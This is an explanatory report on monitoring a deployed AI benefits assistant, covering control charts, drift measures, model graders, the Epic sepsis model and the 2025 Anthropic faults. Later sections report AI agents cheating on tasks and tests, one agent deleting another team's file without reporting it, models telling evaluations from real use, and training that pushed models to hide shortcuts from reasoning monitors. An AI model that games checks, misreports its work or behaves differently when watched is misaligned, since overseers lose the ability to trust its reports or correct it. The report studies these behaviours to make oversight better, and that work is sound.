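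Factories have monitored quality since the 1920s with control charts, which plot a measurement over time between limits it should rarely cross. The limits are usually three standard deviations from the normal level. If a vendor checks 300 answers a week and the normal error rate is 1%, the upper limit is 1% + 3 × √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 300), or 2.7%, so the vendor investigates when nine or more answers are wrong. This produces a false alarm about once every five years. But if the error rate doubles to 2%, the chart takes between six and seven weeks on average to show it, because each week's result is compared with the limit separately.

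A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence instead. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on surgical outcomes, gives a version for yes-or-no results that hospitals often use to monitor surgeons. To watch for a rise from 1% to 2%, the vendor would do the following:

1. Start with a score S of zero.
2. After each checked answer, add ln(0.02 ÷ 0.01) = 0.693 if it is wrong. If it is right, add ln(0.98 ÷ 0.99), which subtracts 0.0102.
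3. If S is now below zero, reset it to zero.
4. If S has reached the limit h, raise the alarm and investigate. Otherwise, go on to the next answer.

When one answer in 100 is wrong, the 99 right answers together subtract 1.005 from S, more than the wrong one adds, so S keeps returning to zero. When one in 50 is wrong, the 49 right answers subtract only 0.497, and S climbs by about 0.2 for every error. The reset to zero prevents a long good spell from building up a negative total that would hide a later fault.

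With 300 checked answers a week and h set at 5.5, the CUSUM gives a false alarm roughly once every six years, slightly less often than the ordinary chart. It detects a doubling after about four weeks on average. The table shows a plausible run with weekly updates.

| Week | Wrong answers in 300 | Change in S | S at end of week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −0.94 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | +0.47 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 6 | +1.17 | 1.64 |
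| 4 | 5 | +0.47 | 2.12 |
| 5 | 7 | +1.88 | 3.99 |
| 6 | 6 | +1.17 | 5.17 |
| 7 | 6 | +1.17 | 6.34 (alarm) |

No single week comes near nine errors, so the ordinary chart never signals. The CUSUM's advantage is greater for smaller shifts. *Example of a Two-Sided CUSUM Chart*, in JMP's software manual, cites a 1976 finding that a CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as an ordinary chart. Either chart would detect a sudden jump to 10% errors within a week.

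The method suits AI systems too. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, a 2023 study, compared several ways of monitoring a deployed model. Naive repeated testing produced many false alarms, while CUSUM schemes kept the false alarm rate near the intended 5% when the aim was to detect any loss of accuracy, however small. Other schemes did better when small losses were acceptable.

A vendor has reason to choose a high limit h, since raising it makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. The agency should therefore specify h, the size of rise to detect and the number of answers to check in its surveillance plan, before anyone knows which weeks will look bad.

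A change in the mix of questions can also raise S even if the assistant has not got worse. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* gives weights that depend on each patient's expected risk, and the same formula works for questions. If the assistant normally gets 5% of hard questions and 0.2% of easy ones wrong, a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds of error would subtract 0.049 from S for a right answer to a hard question and 0.002 for a right answer to an easy one. In a week with many hard questions, the assistant makes more errors, but the chart also subtracts more for each right answer to a hard question.

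### Measuring drift without right answers

All the methods so far need somebody to decide whether answers are right. Drift in the inputs is cheaper to measure, because it requires only a count of what people ask. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check whether new loan applicants resemble those on whom they built a credit score. The user sorts the inputs into categories and compares each category's earlier share, q, with its current share, p:

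PSI = sum over all categories of (p − q) × ln(p ÷ q)

Suppose questions about eligibility rise from 20% of the benefits assistant's traffic to 40%, questions about payment dates fall from 50% to 30%, and questions about documents stay at 30%. The three terms are 0.139, 0.102 and 0, so the index is 0.24.

The agency could read 0.24 as a small change or a significant one, depending on which convention it follows. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) quotes the traditional rule from credit scoring, in which anything from 0.1 to 0.25 is a small change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of measures for medical AI, calls anything above 0.2 significant. Neither rule accounts for sample size. With three categories and 100 questions in each period, chance alone pushes the index above 0.1 about 8% of the time. With 10,000 questions in each period, chance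 almost never does this, and an index as low as 0.0012 would be statistically detectable, though far too small to matter. The review describes work that replaces the fixed cut-offs with ones based on the index's statistical distribution, and these are a better basis for a contract.

The index also becomes infinite if a category is empty in one period but not in the other. A new grant would make this happen on the first day anyone asked about it, unless the agency already had a broad category for everything else.

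A high index doesn't mean that the assistant has got worse. The change above gives an index of 0.24 whether or not it affects the assistant's overall error rate. If the assistant makes errors at the same rate on every topic, the overall rate stays the same. If it gets 3% of eligibility questions, 0.2% of payment questions and 0.5% of document questions wrong, the overall rate rises from 0.85% to 1.41%, and the vendor would be in breach of the 1% limit without having changed the assistant.

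The opposite failure is more dangerous. If the rules change but the questions don't, the index stays at zero while the assistant gives outdated answers. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that monitors should test separately for changes in the data and for losses of performance. An agency can reasonably use a drift measure to decide when to check more answers, but the measure can't show that a vendor has met an accuracy limit.

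### Problems that better sampling can't fix

Statisticians check a system against correct answers, called the ground truth, which often arrive late or never. Staff can compare most eligibility advice with the published rules on the day the assistant gives it. But some advice is wrong only because the claimant left out a fact, which may not emerge until an appeal. If results take eight weeks to arrive, a CUSUM that needs four weeks of data raises its alarm after twelve. At a 2% error rate, the assistant would by then have given 2,400 wrong answers instead of 800. If the assistant wrongly tells someone that she doesn't qualify, and so she never applies, there may be no record of the mistake.

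Acting on an AI system's prediction can also remove the evidence of whether it was correct. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) deals with hospital software that predicts which patients will deteriorate. If doctors treat the patients it warns about, many of them recover, so correct warnings look like false ones. A benefits office would have the same problem if it used a tool to predict who would miss a deadline and staff telephoned everyone on the tool's list.

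The formulas also assume a random sample of independent answers, and user complaints are not a random sample. One workshop participant in Rao and colleagues' study for NIST (2026) expected that only unhappy people would reply to automated requests for feedback, if anyone did. Even a random sample can contain less information than its size suggests. If the vendor picks 60 conversations and checks five answers in each, and the assistant tends to get a whole conversation right or wrong, 300 answers with no failures give little more information than 60 independent ones. The upper bound is then close to 5% rather than 1%.

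A random sample of all answers includes few from small groups. The 100 people a week who ask about the grant for carers would contribute about three answers to a weekly random sample of 300, so collecting 300 clean answers about the grant would take nearly two years. Checking all 100 answers each week would reduce that to three weeks. Agencies should therefore sample more heavily from any group for which a mistake would be especially harmful.

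Some behaviour is too rare to detect with a sample of any practical size. Suppose the assistant reveals another claimant's data once in 100,000 answers. It produces 520,000 answers a year, so the agency should expect about five leaks a year. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would require checking 300,000 answers, which is every answer for 30 weeks, and finding no leaks. The classifier described above would not help, because it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each leak.

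The evidence needed also grows with the harm a mistake would do. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator that regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, and starts with no view on whether the model is safe. On the paper's assumptions, this regulator needs at least 915 clean test results if an unsafe model would do harm in 1% of cases, 9,204 if in 0.1%, and 92,097 if in 0.01%.

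Researchers are looking for ways round this problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers harmful outputs that occur between once in 100,000 and once in a billion responses, which is too rare for plain sampling to be practical. At one in a billion, the benefits assistant would produce a harmful output about once every 1,900 years, but a product that answered a billion questions a day would produce about one a day. The method in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measures a failure under conditions that make it common and extrapolates to conditions in which it is rare. The researchers checked one estimate against a direct count, which found eight failures in 100,000 responses. Even that count is consistent with a true rate of about 3 to 16 in 100,000, and the extrapolation becomes less certain the further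 it goes.

Most agencies couldn't run such methods on a model they only rent. To prevent data leaks, they would do better to restrict which records the assistant can open, so that it can't reveal another claimant's bank details.

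## What controlled tests show about monitors and model versions

The classifier in the last set of calculations caught 95% of bad answers and wrongly flagged 1% of good ones, but those were round numbers chosen to simplify the arithmetic. Researchers test real monitors on answers that people have already marked, or on data in which the researchers have deliberately made a change. The most likely monitor for the benefits assistant is a model grader, a language model that marks another model's answers, because it can get through a week's 10,000 answers overnight.

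### How closely model graders agree with people

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested a grader on questions about statutes, which are fairly similar to benefits questions. The grader marked GPT-4o's answers against official ones, and two of the researchers rated them too. The grader and the researchers agreed on 88.3% of answers. The grader rejected an answer the researchers accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted one they rejected in only 0.9%.

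Those figures imply that the grader caught 97% of the wrong answers but also flagged 15% of the right ones. In a week when 1% of the benefits assistant's answers were wrong, the grader would catch about 97 of the 100 wrong answers and flag 1,485 right ones, and staff would need 158 hours to read them all. Like the classifier in the earlier example, it would be useful only as a screen. Some of the false flags may still deserve a second look. The researchers explain that the grader could reject a true answer for being underspecified, and eligibility advice that leaves out a condition can badly mislead someone.

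This grader was given the official answer. Live questions don't come with one, so a vendor would have to give its grader the benefit rules and should expect more mistakes.

A grader's rate of agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable behaviour, a grader agreed with human raters 86.7% of the time and the raters agreed among themselves 88.9% of the time, so the grader was about as good as another person. The grader in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) did worse by this comparison. It agreed with two of the researchers on 90.2% and 86.0% of answers, while those two researchers agreed with each other on 95.7%.

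An automatic grader can agree with experts about as well as they agree with each other and still mislabel answers on which the experts agree. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studies what chatbots do when a user disagrees with them. On the hardest category, agreement between grader and expert was almost the same as between two experts (0.52 against 0.54 on kappa, which corrects for chance agreement). But when both experts chose the same one of four labels, the grader chose it only 44.9% of the time. Merging the four labels into two, for whether the chatbot kept or dropped its claim, raised the figure to 85.2%. A contract that relies on automatic grading should therefore ask for yes-or-no judgements wherever possible.

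A grader's measured agreement with humans also depends on which humans are chosen. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one grader's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlation (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none) was 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts but 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so carelessness doesn't explain the gap, and using a grader 64 times larger did not close it. A vendor that reports "high agreement with humans" should have to say who those humans were, and for eligibility advice they should be people who decide claims.

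A monitor may also be less accurate on text written by AI, which is all that a vendor monitors. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, a grader's average mark was within 0.01 points of the average from reviewers who did not know who had written each answer. On a stricter test of whether it could stand in for an expert, the grader passed for answers written by people but failed for answers written by language models. Its correlation with human marks for a correct result was also lower on the models' answers, at 0.62 compared with 0.76. The study had few reviewers, but an agency should still ask for accuracy figures on AI-written answers.

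Some graders also favour whichever of two answers comes in a certain position, and some favour the longer one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found on four datasets that stronger graders reduce both biases without removing them. Asking a grader several times and taking a vote added little when the grader kept making the same mistakes. A vendor that compares an old and a new version of the assistant should show the grader each pair in both orders and check whether the new version wins only because its answers are longer.

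### When the grader itself changes

A vendor that upgrades its grader may measure a different error rate for the same assistant. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had the old and new versions of three graders score the same machine-learning research proposals. The table shows how each upgrade affected the average score and which proposals reached the top 30%.

| Upgrade | Average score | Change in the top 30% | Part added by the upgrade |
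|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Slightly stricter, possibly by chance | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | More lenient, with 93% of proposals on one score | 59% | 14 points |

The last column is the fairer measure, because running the same version twice also changes the makeup of the top 30%. The Gemma upgrade changed the selection most but barely moved the average, so a vendor that looked only at averages would have missed it.

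Mistral's failure would also have been easy to miss, because the new version wrote a specific explanation for each proposal even though it gave nearly all of them the same score. An auditor who read twenty explanations would probably have been satisfied. The same version could still tell good work from bad when it reviewed computer code, so a grader's record on one kind of text is poor evidence of how well it grades another.

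Newer graders aren't reliably stricter, more lenient or more accurate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that all five version changes it examined in essay marking shifted the grader's severity, but in no consistent direction. Agreement rose when Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4, then fell by more when Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5.

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new grader with about 200 grading calls, on items of known quality, before it scores anything that matters. If more than half the items get the same score, the vendor should not use the grader. If the ranking of the items changes more between versions than between two runs of the same version, the vendor should rescore the old items or keep the old grader. If the scores have only shifted up or down overall, the vendor can adjust them.

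A later test applied the check to the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which was stricter. The two versions disagreed about 12.5% of the check items at the pass mark, and the check called for an adjustment. On the full set of proposals they disagreed about 33%, which the adjustment reduced only to 19%. The check had identified the right kind of problem but badly understated its size. Research proposals are harder to judge than eligibility advice, but errors this large would break a contract with a 1% limit. The vendor should have people measure the new grader's mistakes again rather than adjust its scores.

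A grader can also lose accuracy without being updated, because the cases or the policy change while it keeps marking as before. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this judge drift. If a deadline moves to June, a grader still using the April rules will pass outdated answers. Rewriting the grader's instructions can fix known mistakes but break cases it used to handle well, so new instructions need the same check as a new grader.

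To tell whether the assistant or the grader has changed, the vendor can keep a few hundred old answers that staff have marked and have the grader score them again every month. The answers stay the same, so if their scores shift by more than the usual variation between runs, the grader has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) deliberately makes a grader stricter by telling it to penalise every error it notices and to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt. An agency that saw only the monthly totals would think the vendor had released a worse assistant.

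### Drift detectors and planted changes

A drift detector is software that monitors a stream of inputs or errors and raises an alarm when the stream seems to have changed. Researchers usually test detectors on artificial data, because then they know exactly when each change happens.

*What Changed?* (2026) ran several detectors on such streams, ten times each, after trying to tune them to raise no alarms on stable data. Two of them, DDM and EDDM, raised false alarms at every setting. Page–Hinkley, a close relative of the CUSUM chart, stopped raising false alarms only at a setting where it also missed every planted change in one dataset. A fourth detector, ADWIN, missed 60% of the changes in that dataset. Requiring zero false alarms is much stricter than allowing one every six years, as for the benefits assistant, so these results don't rule out the CUSUM. They do show that a vendor that promises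 an agency a monitor with no false alarms risks missing real changes.

The tuned detectors that track errors also raised alarms when only the inputs had changed. The researchers count these alarms as mistakes because the detectors are supposed to signal that the model needs retraining, and in these cases it didn't. An agency would still want to know about the change, since a shift towards harder questions can put the vendor in breach, but it should not let such an alarm start retraining automatically. The study's own monitor made no mistakes, though its designers also chose the test.

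*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested five drift detectors under continuous monitoring, with batches of different sizes. Several raised frequent alarms when nothing had changed. The crude remedy described for weekly checks, dividing the permitted false-alarm rate among the tests, removed many of these alarms but made some detectors less sensitive.

False alarms can harm the model as well as waste staff time. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) tested models that keep learning from incoming data, with detectors that signal when to react. In nearly all the combinations tested, many false alarms made the model less accurate. Detection clearly helped on one dataset, but elsewhere even correct alarms led to more errors than having no detector.

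All these tests make detectors look better than they would in practice, because they supply correct answers at once, while a benefits office may wait eight weeks for them. Most also use small predictive models and artificial data, so an agency can learn little from their percentages about a chatbot. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) found that a detector's results vary even among three simple models, which suggests that a vendor should retune its detector after replacing the assistant's model.

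An agency could get better evidence by asking the vendor to run a test. The vendor would take a month of old logs, change one rule in the answer key from a certain date, and show how many days its monitor takes to detect the change. The contract should specify how soon after the change an alarm must come to count as a detection. Otherwise, a monitor that raises an alarm every day will be credited with detecting every change. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* says existing tests leave this time limit unclear.

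### Why each new version needs its own test

Models with similar names can behave very differently. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, whose report is dated six days earlier, cheated in 18.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

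Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting what it had done. A check on whether the space was free would have recorded a success.

None of these scenarios involves a government service, and a chatbot that only answers questions can't delete files, so the rates don't predict how often the benefits assistant would mislead someone. With only 25 scenarios, small differences between models also mean little. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%, which is too close to Astra's rate to justify choosing Astra over it. But if a vendor planned to move an agency's agent from Neon to Hydrogen, perhaps to save money, the agency should test the change before it goes live.

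Sometimes a new version makes little measurable difference. The UK government's AI Security Institute checked 475 runs of its own cybersecurity tests per model for cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the true rates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. An agency has to test an upgrade to learn that it changed little.

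AISI also relied on a model grader, which it revised several times to reduce false alarms and checked against cheating that people had found by hand. It still treats the cheating rates as lower bounds because the grader may miss some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI thinks cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, not only on how capable the model is. A vendor therefore can't safely argue that higher scores on reasoning tests mean its new version must behave better.

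Changes much smaller than a new model also need testing, including changes to an assistant's tone. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* found that models trained to sound friendlier became less reliable and more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Such a model could agree with a user who has misunderstood a filing deadline, which would serve them worse than a curt correction.

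### Whether a model can tell a test from real use

A retest is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it does with the public. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. It scored them by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family did best, and later models may well do better.

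Other researchers have found the same ability by looking inside models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models, and the classifier separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) had already suggested that models could easily recognise some existing deception tests as artificial.

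A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. Li and colleagues asked the models directly and treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly. Their real transcripts came from public sources and may not resemble any one provider's traffic. The style of the model that wrote a transcript also affected the verdicts. The study therefore doesn't show that a benefits assistant would take more care in an agency's quarterly evaluation, but it does show that the agency can't rule this out by assuming the assistant won't notice the evaluation.

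In M-25-22, OMB advises that test data should resemble deployment data as closely as possible. This matters because easy questions inflate scores, and also because the model may recognise unnatural questions as a test. Some of the questions that Li and colleagues put to the models suggest possible cues, such as tidy, planned phrasing or a user who already seems to know the right answer. For example, a policy officer writing a test might put "State the eligibility criteria for the carers' grant", while an applicant is more likely to write that her mum moved in last month and somebody at the clinic mentioned money.

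The agency could build its held-back test set from real enquiries, with personal details removed, and submit them through the public website at ordinary times instead of all at once from a staff account. It should then compare the results with a random sample of live answers. If the assistant answers 99% of the test questions correctly and 96% of the live ones, the agency should find out why. The live questions may be harder, or the test may predate a rule change. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its results, and an agency could reasonably ask a vendor to do that for its own tests.

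### Checking a correction with a different measure

The easiest correction is often to tell the model to stop. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested this with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, using three versions of the instructions. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs with no warning, and in 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Four models cheated more after a warning, although some of those increases may be chance because each model had only 23 runs under each version. The cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test's own infrastructure, so a vendor that counted only web searches would have overstated the improvement.

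Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that in effect penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. These mentions fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

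A vendor should therefore show that a correction worked using a measure it did not use to make the correction. Suppose it retrains the benefits assistant until the classifier flags half as many answers. The assistant may be giving better advice, or it may have learned to word bad advice in ways the classifier misses. Staff can find out by reading a random sample of all the answers, including unflagged ones. If the vendor repairs a data leak by training on 200 variations of the original question, the agency needs 200 different variations to test the repair. If the agency plans to catch misconduct by reading an agent's reasoning, it should ask before buying whether the developer penalised the content of that reasoning during training.

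## What observation of systems in service has found

Nobody knows when a fault began in a system in service, unlike in a controlled test, where researchers plant the fault themselves. The correct answers used to judge the system also often come from records that its own users create. A program that predicts sepsis in hospital patients shows how much this can distort a measurement.

### The Epic sepsis model

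Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies medical records software to many US hospitals, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis several times an hour. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model covering 38,455 stays at their hospital. When they compared a patient who developed sepsis with one who didn't, the model gave the first a higher score 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic's own figure was 76% to 83%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

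The researchers set the alert at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that at this setting the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Only about one in eight patients flagged had sepsis.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning that each hospital should do first. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases, and the 63% figure doesn't depend on the threshold. The hospital would have had to respond to alerts for 38 patients for each of the 183.

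Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently. One researcher, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but objected that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes alone. An agency and a vendor can have the same dispute if they don't agree before the purchase on what counts as a correct answer.

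In a later study of 77,000 patients, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when researchers used its scores from the whole hospital stay, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The figure fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only those from before a blood culture was ordered. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up the doctors' own suspicions. Doctors order cultures and antibiotics when they already think a patient may have sepsis, so even an accurate alert at that point comes too late to help.

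A benefits tool that predicts which claims are fraudulent could get a misleading score in the same way. If one of its inputs is whether a caseworker has asked for extra documents, it will look accurate because the caseworker has already spotted the problem. The contract should therefore specify when the predictions to be scored are made, such as on the day each claim arrives.

### What the newer version showed

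Independent tests of Epic's first sepsis model produced scores from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A vendor's average across all its customers is therefore weak evidence of how well a system works for any one of them.

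Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the first version at every site. But the alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a single threshold for all customers would have worked badly. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of alerted patients had sepsis.

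The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis before the new model could score them reliably, which it can't do in their first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would reduce the share caught there from 60% to about 42%. An agency should ask for the same adjustment whenever a vendor's accuracy figure excludes cases the system couldn't handle.

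Alerts can also affect the records that researchers use to evaluate them. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They ran the new version on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals from March to August 2024. Its performance score was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used. They also calculated its performance every week and detected no drift, which is good evidence of stability, but only for one spring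 and summer.

An agency could also run a benefits tool silently, letting it score real claims for a few months before staff see the results. This is harder with a chatbot because the applicant's next question depends on the chatbot's last answer.

By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version for live predictions, but more than 100 still used the first. A vendor's test results may therefore describe a better version than the one a customer is running.

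### How ChatGPT's answers changed in 2023

Users of a hosted chatbot may have much less choice about when it changes than hospitals, which could stay on the old sepsis model for years. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table gives some of their results for GPT-4.

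| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% right | 51.1% right |
| Writing code that ran and passed its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code after removal of the text around it | 52% | 70% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% right | 82.4% right |
| Questions that require combining several facts, through a standard software tool | 1.2% right | 37.8% right |
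| Opinion survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |

GPT-3.5 moved the other way on prime numbers, from 49.6% to 76.2%. Neither model simply got better or worse.

The first version of the study, which drew more attention, had a serious flaw. Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem*, reported that accuracy fell from 98% to 2%. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that every number in that test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The critics tried composite numbers and concluded that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They believed the model's behaviour had changed but its ability hadn't.

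Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, which produced the figures in the table. The critics had used only composites with no factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were even or ended in five. That probably explains why the March version of GPT-4 did very badly in one test and fairly well in the other. An agency's test set can mislead in the same way if it includes only people who qualify for a benefit, because an assistant that tells everyone they qualify will score well.

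The critics also objected to the coding test, because the June version had only added formatting marks around the code. They were right that the code itself hadn't got worse, and the revised study found that it had improved. But a customer's software would still have failed if it fed the answers straight into another program. The critics accept that a change in behaviour can affect users much as a loss of ability does.

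Average scores did not capture all of the change. GPT-4's score on the medical questions fell only slightly, but 12.2% of its answers changed between March and June. To measure normal variation, Chen and colleagues also ran each version twice on the opinion survey. GPT-3.5's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, whereas 27% differed between the two versions. A vendor comparing two versions of the benefits assistant should likewise report the share of answers that changed and the usual variation between runs.

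The study compared two dated versions that OpenAI kept available separately, so it can't show when behaviour changed or whether either version changed after release. *ChatLog* (2023) tested ChatGPT monthly and daily. According to Chen and colleagues, it found mostly small shifts, below 5%, on common benchmarks. OpenAI acknowledged in July 2023 that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", as quoted in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested, whose scores are no guide to current models. The method is still in use, and GSA now repeats the same tests over time on its USAi platform.

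### What a vendor records in operation

Outside researchers can usually only send questions to a deployed system and read the replies. The vendor also has telemetry, the records a running system sends back to its operator. The table shows what different records could reveal about the benefits assistant.

| Record | What it contains | A fault it could reveal | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
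| Usage logs | Time, model version, server and length of reply, sometimes the full text | Replies half as long after an update | Wrong replies of normal length, if the log omits the text |
| User feedback | Ratings and complaints | Foreign characters in the middle of a reply | A wrong deadline that the applicant believes |
| Automatic classifiers | A flag or score for each reply | More replies containing personal data | A kind of fault that the classifier doesn't cover |
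| Conversation summaries | Topics and counts, without the conversations | A surge of questions about a new grant | A fault in a handful of conversations |
| Repeated tests on the live service | Replies to fixed questions | An April deadline still in use after the rule changed to June | Errors on questions outside the test |

A vendor can produce the summaries without anyone reading the conversations. A language model first writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software then groups similar descriptions, discards groups that are too small to protect privacy, and shows staff only a label and a count for each remaining group. Staff can learn that many people are asking the assistant about the carers' grant, but they can't check from a label whether it answered correctly, and they miss rare faults because the software discards small groups.

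Logs that omit the text are the least intrusive of these records, but they mainly show whether the service is running. Rao and colleagues distinguish operational monitoring, which checks for consistent service across the infrastructure, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended. They list logging across distributed infrastructure as one of the difficulties. An infrastructure fault can make answers worse while every server keeps replying normally. Anthropic had three such faults at once in 2025.

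### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes what went wrong with its Claude models between August and early September 2025. On 5 August, its systems began sending about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

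The other two faults arose from changes that Anthropic deployed in late August. One occasionally produced Thai or Chinese characters in reply to an English question, or obvious errors in code. The other involved a bug in the software that prepares the model's program for Google's chips, and could remove the most likely next word from consideration. Anthropic does not say what percentage of requests either fault affected.

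None of these faults involved a new model, so a contract requiring notice only of model changes would not have covered them. GSA's seven-day notice period wouldn't have helped much either, because it starts when the vendor identifies a harmful change. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August and fixed the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

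Anthropic had been running benchmarks and safety tests and releasing changes to small groups of users first. It says these tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also relied too heavily on noisy tests. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

The first fault would have been hard to find by sampling the benefits assistant's answers. Suppose 1% of answers are normally wrong and 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server. If every misrouted request got a wrong answer, the error rate would rise to about 1.8%, and the agency would need to check roughly 1,200 answers to have an 80% chance of noticing the rise. If only a quarter of them did, the rate would rise to about 1.2%, and the agency would need to check about 16,300 answers for the same chance.

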